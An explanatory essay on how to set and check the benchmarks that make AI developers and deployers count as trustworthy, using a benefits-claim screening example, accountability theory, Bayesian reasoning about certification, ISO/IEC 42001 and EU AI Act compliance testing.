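# Setting and Verifying the Benchmarks That Make AI Controllers Count as Trustworthy

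## What a trustworthiness threshold is and why accountability needs one

A trustworthiness threshold is the set of conditions that the person or organisation that controls an AI system must meet to count as deserving trust for a stated purpose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) states the underlying idea in *AI and Trust*: "If we want trustworthy AI, we need trustworthy AI controllers." Anyone who holds an AI company to account needs a threshold, because somebody has to decide whether the company did well enough.

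Schneier argues that AI systems have no agency of their own. People build, train and control them, mostly inside for-profit corporations, so some human is always responsible for what a system does, though he allows that this may change. He therefore thinks lawmakers are mistaken when they "try to regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them." At a Toronto event described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI and trust*, he criticized the EU AI Act for this mistake, while supporting it as a starting point.

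Schneier's charge goes too far in its account of who bears the legal duties. The EU Act puts those duties on companies and public bodies, because regulators cannot fine software. His charge is better supported as a description of what regulators examine. Many of the requirements concern properties of the system, such as its accuracy, and a company might meet those for one product without anyone assessing the company itself.

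Schneier does not define "controller". A workable definition is a person or organisation that builds, trains, deploys or directs an AI system and can be held accountable for it. Laws divide this group differently. The EU AI Act has "providers", who develop a system and market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use one in their work. California's law on frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose ones) singles out "large frontier developers", companies with high revenues that train the models requiring the most compute. Privacy law's "data controller", who decides why and how to process personal data, is a narrower idea.

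Suppose a company sells a benefits office an AI system that reads each claim and marks it either for payment or for a closer look by a caseworker. In EU terms, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The office would usually also be the data controller, and the company would process data on the office's instructions. California's frontier law would probably cover neither. Yet each controls part of what happens to a claimant and can answer for that part.

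Several parties may be behind an AI controller. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications, distinguishes between the company that trains the base model, whoever fine-tunes it, whoever builds the application and whoever deploys it. Each leaves different records that it can use to account for its actions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) accepts some imprecision in where the law draws these boundaries, as long as an identifiable entity bears each obligation.

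Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) take the focus on controllers further for the largest developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to select companies, for instance by annual research spending, and to look at a company's activities as a whole. Some of the risks they worry about, such as an insider sabotaging safety-critical systems, are not properties of any model. But they expressly exclude narrow systems like those that process insurance claims, so their argument does not directly apply to benefits screening. A simpler reason to focus on the company there is that it can change the system after the office has bought it. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this point about AI assistants, whose developers keep discretionary control over the assistants' behavior. Chaturvedi and colleagues likewise point out that the system a regulator inspects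 may not be the one running a week later.

### Trust and deserving it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can easily exist without the other. The benefits office may trust the company because its salespeople were charming, and claimants may distrust a system that treats them well. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cites a British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Such figures measure attitudes and don't help a patient judge a particular doctor. O'Neill holds that trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed.

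Trustworthiness is much harder to observe, and O'Neill thinks the difficulty is fundamental because untrustworthy people can succeed only by hiding their untrustworthiness. Outsiders therefore depend on indirect evidence, and she treats audits and other forms of accountability as ways of producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in a party that really is trustworthy. A threshold can supply only justified trust. If the benefits company meets a well-chosen set of conditions, the office has good reason to rely on it, but the company may still be concealing something.

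Philosophers treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. They disagree about whether B's motive matters. On some accounts, B is trustworthy if B will do X, whatever its motive. Critics reply that this describes mere reliability, which an alarm clock can have, and that trustworthiness requires goodwill or some moral commitment.

Schneier avoids most of this dispute by separating interpersonal trust from social trust. Asking a friend to carry a package across town requires trust in the friend's character, while mailing it only requires trust that the postal service will deliver it. Social trust depends on reliability and predictability. Laws and security technologies create it among strangers, and a trustworthiness threshold is also a tool for this kind of trust.

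Motive still matters to some extent. O'Neill lists it among the things people need evidence about, along with honesty, reliability and competence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise separates "competence trust" from "alignment trust", the belief that an assistant or its developers have the right motives. If the benefits office paid the company for every claim it turned down, an outsider could find the problem in the contract but not in any accuracy score. So a threshold can take some account of motive by using facts that an outsider can check.

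Unlike the office, claimants did not choose the system. They may not know it exists, and they cannot take their claim elsewhere. Knowles and Richards argue in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) that this is normal for the public, who are subject to AI but cannot assess each system they meet. On their account, public trust has to rest on rules and on seeing somebody enforce them. That is a good argument for a public threshold, but it does not mean people owe their trust to every system that passes. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) points to research on people who have lived with surveillance or discrimination, who may rationally distrust a system even when it complies with every formal principle.

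### Accountability and the standard behind a verdict

The most widely used account of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

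In the benefits case, the company would report to a forum, either the office or a regulator, on how many claims it flagged and how it handled complaints. The forum would question whether the figures were adequate and the conduct legitimate, and then pass judgement. Bovens insists that the company must face possible consequences, because otherwise it is only volunteering information. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave the penalty to parliament. Publishing error rates online makes a company transparent, but it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense because no particular body has to scrutinise them.

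The AI system cannot take the actor's place. Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) observes that in too many cases nobody can question or sanction today's AI. People may still act as if they could, and *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that human-like AI encourages this.

Bovens's seven conditions for accountability do not include a standard, though his word "judgement" implies one. Later writers made the standard explicit. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) lists it as one of seven features of any accountability relation and describes it as the "principles, rules, and benchmarks" for assessing conduct.

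Accountability doesn't always require a standard that exists beforehand. Voters remove governments without publishing criteria, and a minister can lose office over a scandal that no rule covered. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts formulating standards as part of accountability, along with applying them. But Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts judge against detailed standards from statute or precedent. When a company could lose its market over a verdict, there are two reasons to judge it against existing standards, as courts do.

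One reason to set a threshold is to give fair notice. A company that does not know whether the office will tolerate two wrongly flagged claims in a hundred, or ten, cannot design for either figure. Bovens remarks that actors often anticipate a forum's disapproval and change course early. Much of the good that accountability does comes from this anticipation, which works only if the actor can tell what the forum will disapprove of.

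The forum also needs a threshold. An office that turns the company down without a stated standard can base its verdict only on its own impression, and cannot show that it would have treated a competitor the same way. Kettl (2008), writing about American public administration, warned that fuzzier standards lead to more arbitrary enforcement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, described both problems in 2026. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* asserts that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers have no fair notice of what is required. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years, with no external standard to prevent it. A company that writes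 its own standard knows what the standard requires, but others have little basis for holding the company accountable.

Stating a standard also has drawbacks. O'Neill complains that under tick-box regimes staff end up "watching the boxes and not the patient", which is a real warning about badly chosen standards. She also points out that public trust fell during decades of tighter accountability in Britain and elsewhere, but this shows less than it seems to, because by her own argument polls of trust are poor evidence about trustworthiness.

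Different forums also apply different criteria to the same actor, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The benefits office may care most about speed, a court about legality, and a claimants' charity about how many families are left waiting for money, so the same company could satisfy one and fail another. Writing down a threshold does not settle that conflict, but it forces somebody to state whose criteria the threshold contains.

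### Benchmarks, test suites and pass marks

"Benchmark" has two meanings in this field that are often confused. To machine-learning researchers it usually means a fixed set of scored tasks, such as TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions test whether a model gives truthful answers. To auditors it means a requirement they judge a system against. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) uses the auditors' meaning in its "system accountability benchmark", a list of 56 criteria covering a system's data, model and code as well as the system as a whole.

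Calling the set of tasks a *test suite* and keeping *benchmark* for the stated requirement is safer, and the difference matters in practice. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed eight public machine-learning test suites and found that all of them measure outputs. None measures whether human oversight has any substance or whether anyone acts on a failure, so a controller could score well on all eight with both questions still open.

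A *pass mark* is the value that a controller or system must reach on one measure. Chaturvedi and colleagues give an example from a tool that checks AI answers against medical guidelines. An answer makes four claims and the guidelines support three, so it scores 0.75. This is below the pass mark of 0.85, so the answer goes to a person to check. Whoever runs the tool has to set the pass mark by weighing false alarms against missed errors, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. For this reason, the review calls the choice an accountability decision as well as a technical one.

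The *trustworthiness threshold* is the full set of benchmarks, including their pass marks and any conditions without a number. If the benefits company wrongly flags few enough claims to reach a pass mark but keeps no records that would let a claimant appeal, it has not met the threshold.

"Threshold" can also mean a cutoff that decides which developers a law covers. Crossing this kind of threshold gives a developer legal duties but doesn't show that the developer is trustworthy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses thresholds based on, for example, development cost or number of commercial users. ARI would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

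### What the benefits office would have to settle

The office has to settle five questions before it can call the company trustworthy. The answers below are invented, and their figures are placeholders.

| Question | Too loose to judge by | Definite enough to judge by |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy for what? | Handling benefit claims | Sorting new housing-support claims, with a caseworker deciding every flagged one |
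| Shown by what? | Accuracy and fairness | The share of valid claims wrongly flagged, for each group of claimants, plus complaint records |
| How well? | Few errors | At most 2 valid claims in 100 wrongly flagged in any group |
| Checked by whom? | Independent experts | An auditor whom the office appoints, with access to the decision logs |
| With what effect? | Approval | Permission to use the system for one year, which the office can withdraw |

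The purpose entry specifies the X in "A trusts B to do X". Evidence about housing claims may be of little use for disability claims, where the files are longer and depend more on medical judgement. If the office later lets the system reject claims without a caseworker, the office is relying on the company for something new and needs a new verdict.

An office cannot test software against a loose standard, even one everyone agrees with. The US standards agency NIST, for example, lists fairness among the broad characteristics of trustworthy AI, but an office cannot score fairness until it has picked something to count. Picking means taking a side, because there is no agreed definition of trustworthiness to settle the choice. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a survey of the research literature, found no unified concept, only "contested terrain". Allowing 2 in 100 valid claims to be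 held up by mistake also means taking a side. At that rate, an office with 50,000 valid claims a year could wrongly hold up 1,000 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how long a flagged family waits for its money, which no test of the software will measure.

Part of deciding how to check a system is deciding who carries the burden of proof. The Institute for Advanced Study's *AI Accountability* (2023) puts it on designers and deployers, who must demonstrate that their products are safe and effective. European privacy law similarly requires the data controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance", a rule Novelli and colleagues quote. But a company's own demonstration is the evidence most open to the masking that O'Neill describes, which is why an auditor is needed.

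The other answers need to be more rigorous when passing has greater consequences. If a pass only lets the office run a three-month trial, with caseworkers reviewing every claim, a rough standard may be enough. But that standard would be a poor basis for a legal defence against claimants who lost their rent money.

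## From a system's results to a judgment about its controller

Suppose the benefits company's system passed its test because, in every group of claimants, it wrongly flagged no more than 2 valid claims in 100. The office has learned much less about the company than about the software, because careless companies can also field software that passes. The company may have licensed a good model from another developer, or it may depend on two talented engineers and have no plan for replacing them. At the time of the test, it had not yet had to answer a complaint or admit a fault.

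### How much a pass reveals

Bayes' rule gives how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose half of 200 companies are careful, meaning that they monitor their systems, fix faults and admit to them. Systems from 95 of the careful companies and 60 of the careless ones pass the test. The office therefore sees 155 passes, 95 of them from careful companies, so the probability that a passing company is careful is 61%. Before the test it was 50%, so the office has not learned much.

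If only 10 of the careless companies pass, the office sees 105 passes, and the probability that a passing company is careful rises to 95/105, or about 90%. The whole increase comes from more careless companies failing, since the careful companies did no better than before.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a company is careful by the ratio of the careful companies' pass rate to the careless companies' pass rate. That ratio is about 1.6 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. If it were 1, a pass would be no evidence about whether the company is careful, however well the test measured the software.

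| Careful companies that pass | Careless companies that pass | Probability of care after a pass | Probability of care after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 100% | 60% | 63% | 0% |
| 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

The second row shows that making the test easier for careful companies barely helps. The test in the last row is so demanding that 30 in 100 careful companies fail it. A pass is still nearly as convincing as in the row above, though the careful companies that failed could fairly complain. The first row shows that an easy test can be useful for excluding companies even when a pass is weak evidence of care. A fail there lowers the probability of care from 50% to 11%.

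The probability that a company that passes a test is careful also depends on how common careful companies are. If only one company in five is careful, a pass on the easy test raises the probability from 20% to 28%, and a pass on the test that stops most careless companies raises it to 70%.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because nobody has a list of companies known to be careless. But the rule shows that, for any proposed benchmark, the office should ask how often an untrustworthy company would fail it. A stricter accuracy requirement may catch few careless companies if they can buy an accurate model from a supplier. A second accuracy test adds little, since the purchased model will probably pass both. The office might learn more by asking what the company did about its last three faults, because a careless company is less likely to have a good answer.

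The example assumes that every company takes the test. When certification is voluntary, untrustworthy companies may be especially keen to apply, and if the certifier is lax, certified companies can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School compared TRUSTe's privacy seals with safety ratings from another service, SiteAdvisor, across more than 500,000 popular websites. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman blames certifiers that did little to verify the sites that applied. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

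TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding and called its own process rigorous. It said that on average 12% of applicants did not earn the seal, and that every site that did had to change something first. Neither figure refutes the finding. The rejection rate is informative only if the rejected applicants were mostly the untrustworthy ones, and TRUSTe's figure does not show whether they were. About 95% of the sites with a seal were fine by SiteAdvisor's ratings, but the seal was still a poor guide because the sites without one did even better.

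### What there is to find out about an organisation

"Careful" has so far stood for several qualities at once. In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published a well-known model in management research that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Singh and Mayer apply it to AI in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. Ability is proficiency at the task. Benevolence is concern for the interests of the person doing the trusting, and integrity is consistent adherence to values that person finds acceptable.

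Judgments of benevolence and integrity can differ. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI favours married applicants for mortgages. A married couple who think this unfair to single people would see high benevolence towards themselves but low integrity. Similarly, in the benefits case, a company that did everything to save the office money might seem benevolent to the office but hostile to a family waiting for rent support.

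Singh and Mayer insist on judging the technology together with the organisation that uses it. Their scorecard combines the three qualities with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, with questions for each combination. One is whether the AI computes its fairness criteria honestly, without altering the ranges used. Another is whether it seeks to make corrections when problems emerge. Although they word such questions as if they were about the AI, the answers depend on people.

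They also define trustworthiness as the trusting party's perception of these qualities, but a threshold has to concern the qualities themselves. The three qualities are a useful list of things for the office to gather evidence about.

The list in O'Neill's lecture is similar. Competence corresponds to ability, honesty and reliability cover much of integrity, and motivation comes closest to benevolence. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, quotes a shorter version without motivation, "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". A benefits company that cares nothing for claimants but keeps its promises because it doesn't want to lose the contract could satisfy the shorter list. That is probably enough for whatever the contract covers and the office can check, but not if the company discovers an error that no one else could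 find and that would be expensive to fix.

Tests of the system measure one part of ability well, which is how the software performs on the day of the test. The company's ability to notice and repair a fault shows only when something goes wrong, or in a drill where the office plants an error and times the response. Tests reveal even less about integrity and benevolence. The office needs evidence of conduct to judge those, especially conduct that required some sacrifice from the company. Careless companies also keep promises that require no sacrifice, so by Bayes' rule keeping them is little evidence of either quality.

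Such evidence is often ambiguous. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions. They conclude that internal governance is fragile and that outsiders can't rely on it as a signal. That seems right, but the reorganisations alone don't show that any of the three companies became less careful. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so an outsider would need to know whether the work continued.

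A company that files many incident reports may have a bad system, or it may be unusually honest. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that a company that documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a list of them, while a competitor that says little avoids this risk. An office that only counted reports would discourage disclosure further. It would do better to compare the company's reports with what it learns from claimants and caseworkers, and to look for serious faults that the company knew about and did not report.

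Suppose that 80% of careful companies would report a serious fault before anyone else found it, and 20% of careless ones would. One such report multiplies the odds that a company is careful by four. If the company has already passed the easy test, the probability that it is careful rises from 61% to 86%. This assumes that careless companies with good software are no more likely to report a fault than other careless companies. That is plausible here because the quality of a licensed model has little to do with whether managers admit faults.

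### Process benchmarks and ISO/IEC 42001

One way to examine the company more directly is to set benchmarks for how it works. The leading example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of performance for the product. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says that companies must make clear who is responsible for their AI, examine its risks, keep records of what they decide, track how well it works and deal with any problems. A benefits company could meet all these requirements and still flag too many valid claims, as long as it had a procedure for noticing the errors.

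Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits. ISO (2025) has issued a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence and rigour these bodies need. In January 2026, Britain's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA. But Omkar Joshi, who runs BSI's AI business, counted only 500 to 600 worldwide in an interview for Yicai's Chinese business programme *信任的锚点* ("The Anchor of Trust", 2026). By comparison, GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, and nearly 1.5 million for the quality standard ISO 9001.

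A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes. The one Microsoft describes for Microsoft 365 Copilot applies to that product and its chat version. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* describes the company's certificate as independent validation that AWS "is taking proactive steps to manage risks and opportunities" in AI. That modest claim is probably accurate, but the auditors did not check whether AWS's systems are safe.

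If auditors only read documents, a careless company could probably pass by writing good ones. Joshi says that BSI's auditors check whether human oversight is real or just a ticked box, and by real he means that a person can explain, challenge and overrule the AI's decisions. An audit that checked this thoroughly would fail many of the companies that the benefits office would want to avoid. But BSI helped draft the standard and sells certification to it, so his description of the audits is not independent evidence that they work.

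Better evidence exists for an older process standard, OHSAS 18001, which covers occupational health and safety and likewise examines procedures, not injury rates. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from some of the world's largest certifiers with US injury data. They found that certified workplaces tended to be safer, partly because the standard attracted workplaces that already had fewer injuries. This is good enough for a buyer who only wants to pick a safe supplier, and it is the reverse of what Edelman found for TRUSTe.

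Frank Huess Hedlund reached a similar conclusion about the NOSA 5-Star System, a South African safety scheme. He argued, while stressing the uncertainties, that companies committed to it had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturing in general.

So a process benchmark can be evidence about results, but each one has to be tested against data. That would be difficult for ISO/IEC 42001 today. Viswanathan and colleagues had injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that the United States has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

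### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think that process benchmarks leave out the most important thing, which is real-world results. They use "responsible AI" for internal practices and "trustworthy AI" for real-world results that an outsider can verify. They also distinguish outputs, which are properties of the system in a controlled setting, such as test scores, from outcomes, which are what happens to people after deployment. The share of valid claims that the software wrongly flags in a test is an output, and the number of families who fall behind on rent because of a wrong flag is an outcome.

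Their argument begins with buyers, who cannot tell careful companies from those that merely advertise care. Buyers therefore discount everyone's claims, and careful companies cannot recover the cost of their efforts. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in used-car sales and called it the "market for lemons". As evidence, they cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners. About 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but the results fit the argument.

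They then rated ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act, the US government's voluntary risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001. No instrument scored better than "Partial" on impact, and ISO/IEC 42001, which scored "Strong" on assurance, scored "None" on impact. They write that a system could meet the requirements of all three and still bring no measurable benefit to any user.

They also rated ISO/IEC 42001's value as a market signal "None", which looks too harsh. Bologa calls it AI's first global trust mark, and Joshi reports that large technology companies often require such standards of their suppliers. Buyers do seem to act on the certificate, but how much they can learn from it remains in doubt.

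Their remedy is independent certification in tiers. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already produce, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of good outcomes. They borrow the grading of evidence from medicine and partial credit from LEED, a rating system for green buildings. Certifiers would assess deployed systems over time and have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

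The proposal's most unusual requirement is evidence of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that avoiding harm is not enough to justify a technology with known risks, because people would be accepting those risks for nothing. This is a persuasive condition for deployment, particularly when the system affects claimants, who did not choose it. If it does not get valid claims paid faster or more accurately than the procedure it replaced, there is little reason to expose them to its errors.

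Benefit is less persuasive as a condition for trusting the company. A company can be competent and honest about a product that turns out to be of little use. Benefit becomes evidence about the company mainly when the company has promised it. For example, if the company promised in the sales contract that the software would cut waiting times by a third, the office can check whether it did, and a large shortfall would count against the company's competence or honesty.

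Outcomes are also difficult to use as benchmarks because they arrive late and are hard to attribute. A wrongly flagged family may lose its home eight months later, and by then the company may have replaced the model twice. If hardship among claimants falls in the year after the office installs the software, the cause might be the software, six new caseworkers or lower rents. The office could introduce the system in some districts before others and compare them, but a small office may have too few districts to learn much.

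The deployer also affects the results. Two offices could run identical software, with one clearing flagged claims in two days and the other in six weeks. The outcomes for families would be very different, and the company would have caused none of the difference. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would accept this, since they want to certify deployed systems rather than models. But a certificate for a deployed system covers the company and the office together, so a third office could not take it as evidence about the company alone.

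They answer an objection about feasibility by saying that frontier developers already have test results, monitoring logs, governance documents and incident records, which certifiers would only need to standardise and verify. But most of that is evidence about outputs and processes, so the lowest tier would resemble a stricter version of what buyers can get today. Anything really new would come only with the higher tiers, where the measurements are least developed. They also concede that buyers may not care about the label, and they want to build it into procurement rules and insurance pricing.

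Before the benefits office signs a contract, it has no outcomes from its own use of the system, so it has to rely on tests, process evidence and the company's conduct elsewhere. A year later it has its own outcomes, and it would be odd to renew the contract based on procedures alone.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

A threshold can use good measures and still test for the wrong thing. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the European Commission makes this mistake because its policy treats "trustworthy" as if it meant "posing acceptable risks". They criticize the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the law the EU later adopted, and discuss only public-sector AI, which includes cases like the benefits office.

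The proposal for the EU AI Act supports the critics' argument. It prohibited AI practices whose risks were "unacceptable" and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". High-risk systems were also to undergo a conformity assessment before going on the market, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". The adopted Act keeps much of this structure. According to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, the Act uses risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark that high-risk systems carry. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports similar criticism from healthcare, where trust depends heavily on relationships between patients, providers and regulators.

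"Proxy" is a fairer word than "conflation", since a lawmaker can knowingly use an imperfect proxy. How good the proxy is depends on how often a system's risk is acceptable but its company is untrustworthy, or the reverse, and both can easily happen in the benefits case. One company's system wrongly flags 1 valid claim in 100, and the company deletes complaints. The system's risk may be acceptable, but nobody should trust the company. A competitor warns the office that its own system wrongly flags 6 in 100 disability claims and advises against using it for them. That risk is too high, but the warning is a reason to trust the competitor more.

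Laux and colleagues are therefore right about the concepts, but how much the mistake matters depends on what the verdict is for. A regulator deciding whether a product may go on sale can reasonably ask whether its risks are acceptable, as regulators do for household appliances. The mistake matters more if the office takes permission to sell the product as proof that the company is honest. The Act's requirements do cover organisations to some extent. A new European quality management standard, EN 18286, also covers how providers run their quality controls, but those controls are again mostly a matter of competence.

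Laux and colleagues also hold that trustworthiness develops over time, through repeated checks and communication, so nobody can sensibly call a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market. They are partly right, since a record of keeping commitments and handling complaints builds up only with use. The adopted Act provides for monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents, and the 2021 proposal also had monitoring rules, so the law does not rely only on one early assessment. For high-risk systems, however, CEPA notes that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties until 2027 and 2028. And the office still has to decide yes or no on a particular day, even if its evidence is a matter of degree.

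Official labels could also lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. Laux and colleagues reviewed 71 works on trust and public-sector AI, 33 of them empirical. In one study from Japan, people were more inclined to trust AI-assisted care plans when told that a human remained involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance might raise trust even if the human had almost no influence. None of the 33 empirical studies had participants from the EU, so they provide little evidence of how Europeans would react to the Act. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* adds that the adopted Act sets no explicit policy goal for human trust, although its first article includes a promise to promote "trustworthy" AI.

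The remaining objection is about who decides what is acceptable. Laux and colleagues expected developers to make most of these judgments under the 2021 proposal. The word "acceptable" gave developers wide discretion, and they want to sell their products. A study summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute contrasts the Commission's draft, which would have required developers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with the Parliament's, which asked what was "reasonably" acceptable. The study favours the Parliament's version as a better fit with trustworthy AI and a proportionate burden on companies.

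Under either wording, the benefits company and the office would gain from accepting a risk that falls on claimants. Giving claimants a say in the 2-in-100 limit would make it fairer. But it would still cover only the software's errors, so a company that deletes complaints could meet it.

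## Turning broad qualities into measures

The limit of 2 wrongly flagged claims in 100 covers one kind of error in one product. The benefits office started with a vaguer goal, software that works properly and treats claimants fairly, and had to make several choices to turn it into a number.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US agency's AI Risk Management Framework, also starts with broad qualities. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. The chapter sets no pass marks and says that people should use judgment to choose metrics and thresholds. NIST is now revising the framework.

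People still have a lot to decide, because the characteristics can conflict. When data are scarce, for example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate. NIST points out that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. It also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is easy to forget when adding up scores.

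### From a principle to a test

Robustness, which NIST counts as part of validity, is a good example of turning a principle into a test because researchers have documented each step. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the EU AI Act into technical requirements for large language models and matches them with existing test suites. The table shows one of its paths from principle to test.

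| Step | What it contains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI should cope with problems, resist attempts to alter its use and minimise unintended harm | |
| Requirement | High-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of robustness | How much is enough |
| Measurable property | A model's answers stay correct when the wording of a question changes | Everything outside the model |
| Metric | How far accuracy falls on altered questions, as a score from 0 to 1 | Who suffers from the errors, and how badly |
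| Test | MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with dialects, misspellings and paraphrases added | The documents that the system will really handle |

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. Guldimann and colleagues explain that legal texts state general requirements and leave judges room for discretion. That is sensible in a law that covers both medical devices and exam grading, but no one can tell from a robustness score of 0.83 whether a system complies.

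The next step leaves out more of what the Act covers. The Act also mentions organisational measures and technical redundancy, so a benefits office might become more robust by having clerks take over whenever the software fails. No test of a language model would detect that improvement. Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation because they had no access to the rest of any system.

A single score hides which claimants the errors affect. Suppose misspellings reduce the benefits software's accuracy from 95% to 90%. The added errors might be spread evenly, or they might fall almost entirely on claimants writing in their second language. Exam questions with added misspellings are also a poor test of how the software would handle a scanned letter from a landlord.

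Each of these steps is defensible, and nothing could be measured without them. But reporting the result under the name of the principle is a problem, because a model that scores well on reworded exam questions then gets a high score for "technical robustness and safety".

### What two translations could not measure

In an earlier attempt in 2022, Gursoy and Kakadiaris sorted their 56 criteria by the part of the system the auditor examines and by type of activity (development, assessment, mitigation or assurance). An auditor rates the system on each criterion, either as satisfactory or not, or on a scale such as poor to excellent. The ratings appear as coloured arcs on a circular "system card".

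Some criteria are definite. A system that runs without human oversight fails the oversight criterion, whatever its use. The accuracy criterion is much looser because the auditor has to decide whether the metric is appropriate, the test data are suitable and the accuracy is acceptable. These decisions make up most of the steps in the table above.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris had no mature way to assess some criteria, such as insurance for AI systems or the diversity of the development team. Others, including most documentation criteria, allow only a qualitative assessment, which depends heavily on the auditor. They also thought it infeasible to reduce the ratings to one score or a pass/fail decision without considering the particular system's social and legal context. They were right not to offer a universal formula, since a general framework can't account for the context of every system. But an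 office that must accept or reject a product needs a decision rule, and it knows its own context.

COMPL-AI went further towards numerical scores. Guldimann and colleagues ran up to 23 test suites on 12 language models, and the overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo highest. Those models are now old, but the gaps in measurement are still instructive. The researchers had no tests for the Act's principle of human agency and oversight, because it concerns how people use a system, not the model inside it. Corrigibility, the ease of correcting or reversing an outcome, had no clear technical definition. They also found no adequate tools for explaining a language model's answers or measuring how explainable those answers are.

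The Act calls for people who use a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output. As a substitute for interpretability, the tests measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated benefits system would help a caseworker see which results need a closer look. But the caseworker could know that a flag is 70% likely to be correct and still not know what is wrong with the claim.

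Two other tests gave all 12 models the same result. Every model got full marks for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them, and zero for traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark for its text. Although the zeros identified a missing feature, the full marks were no evidence of good privacy protection, since a test that every model passes does not separate careful developers from careless ones.

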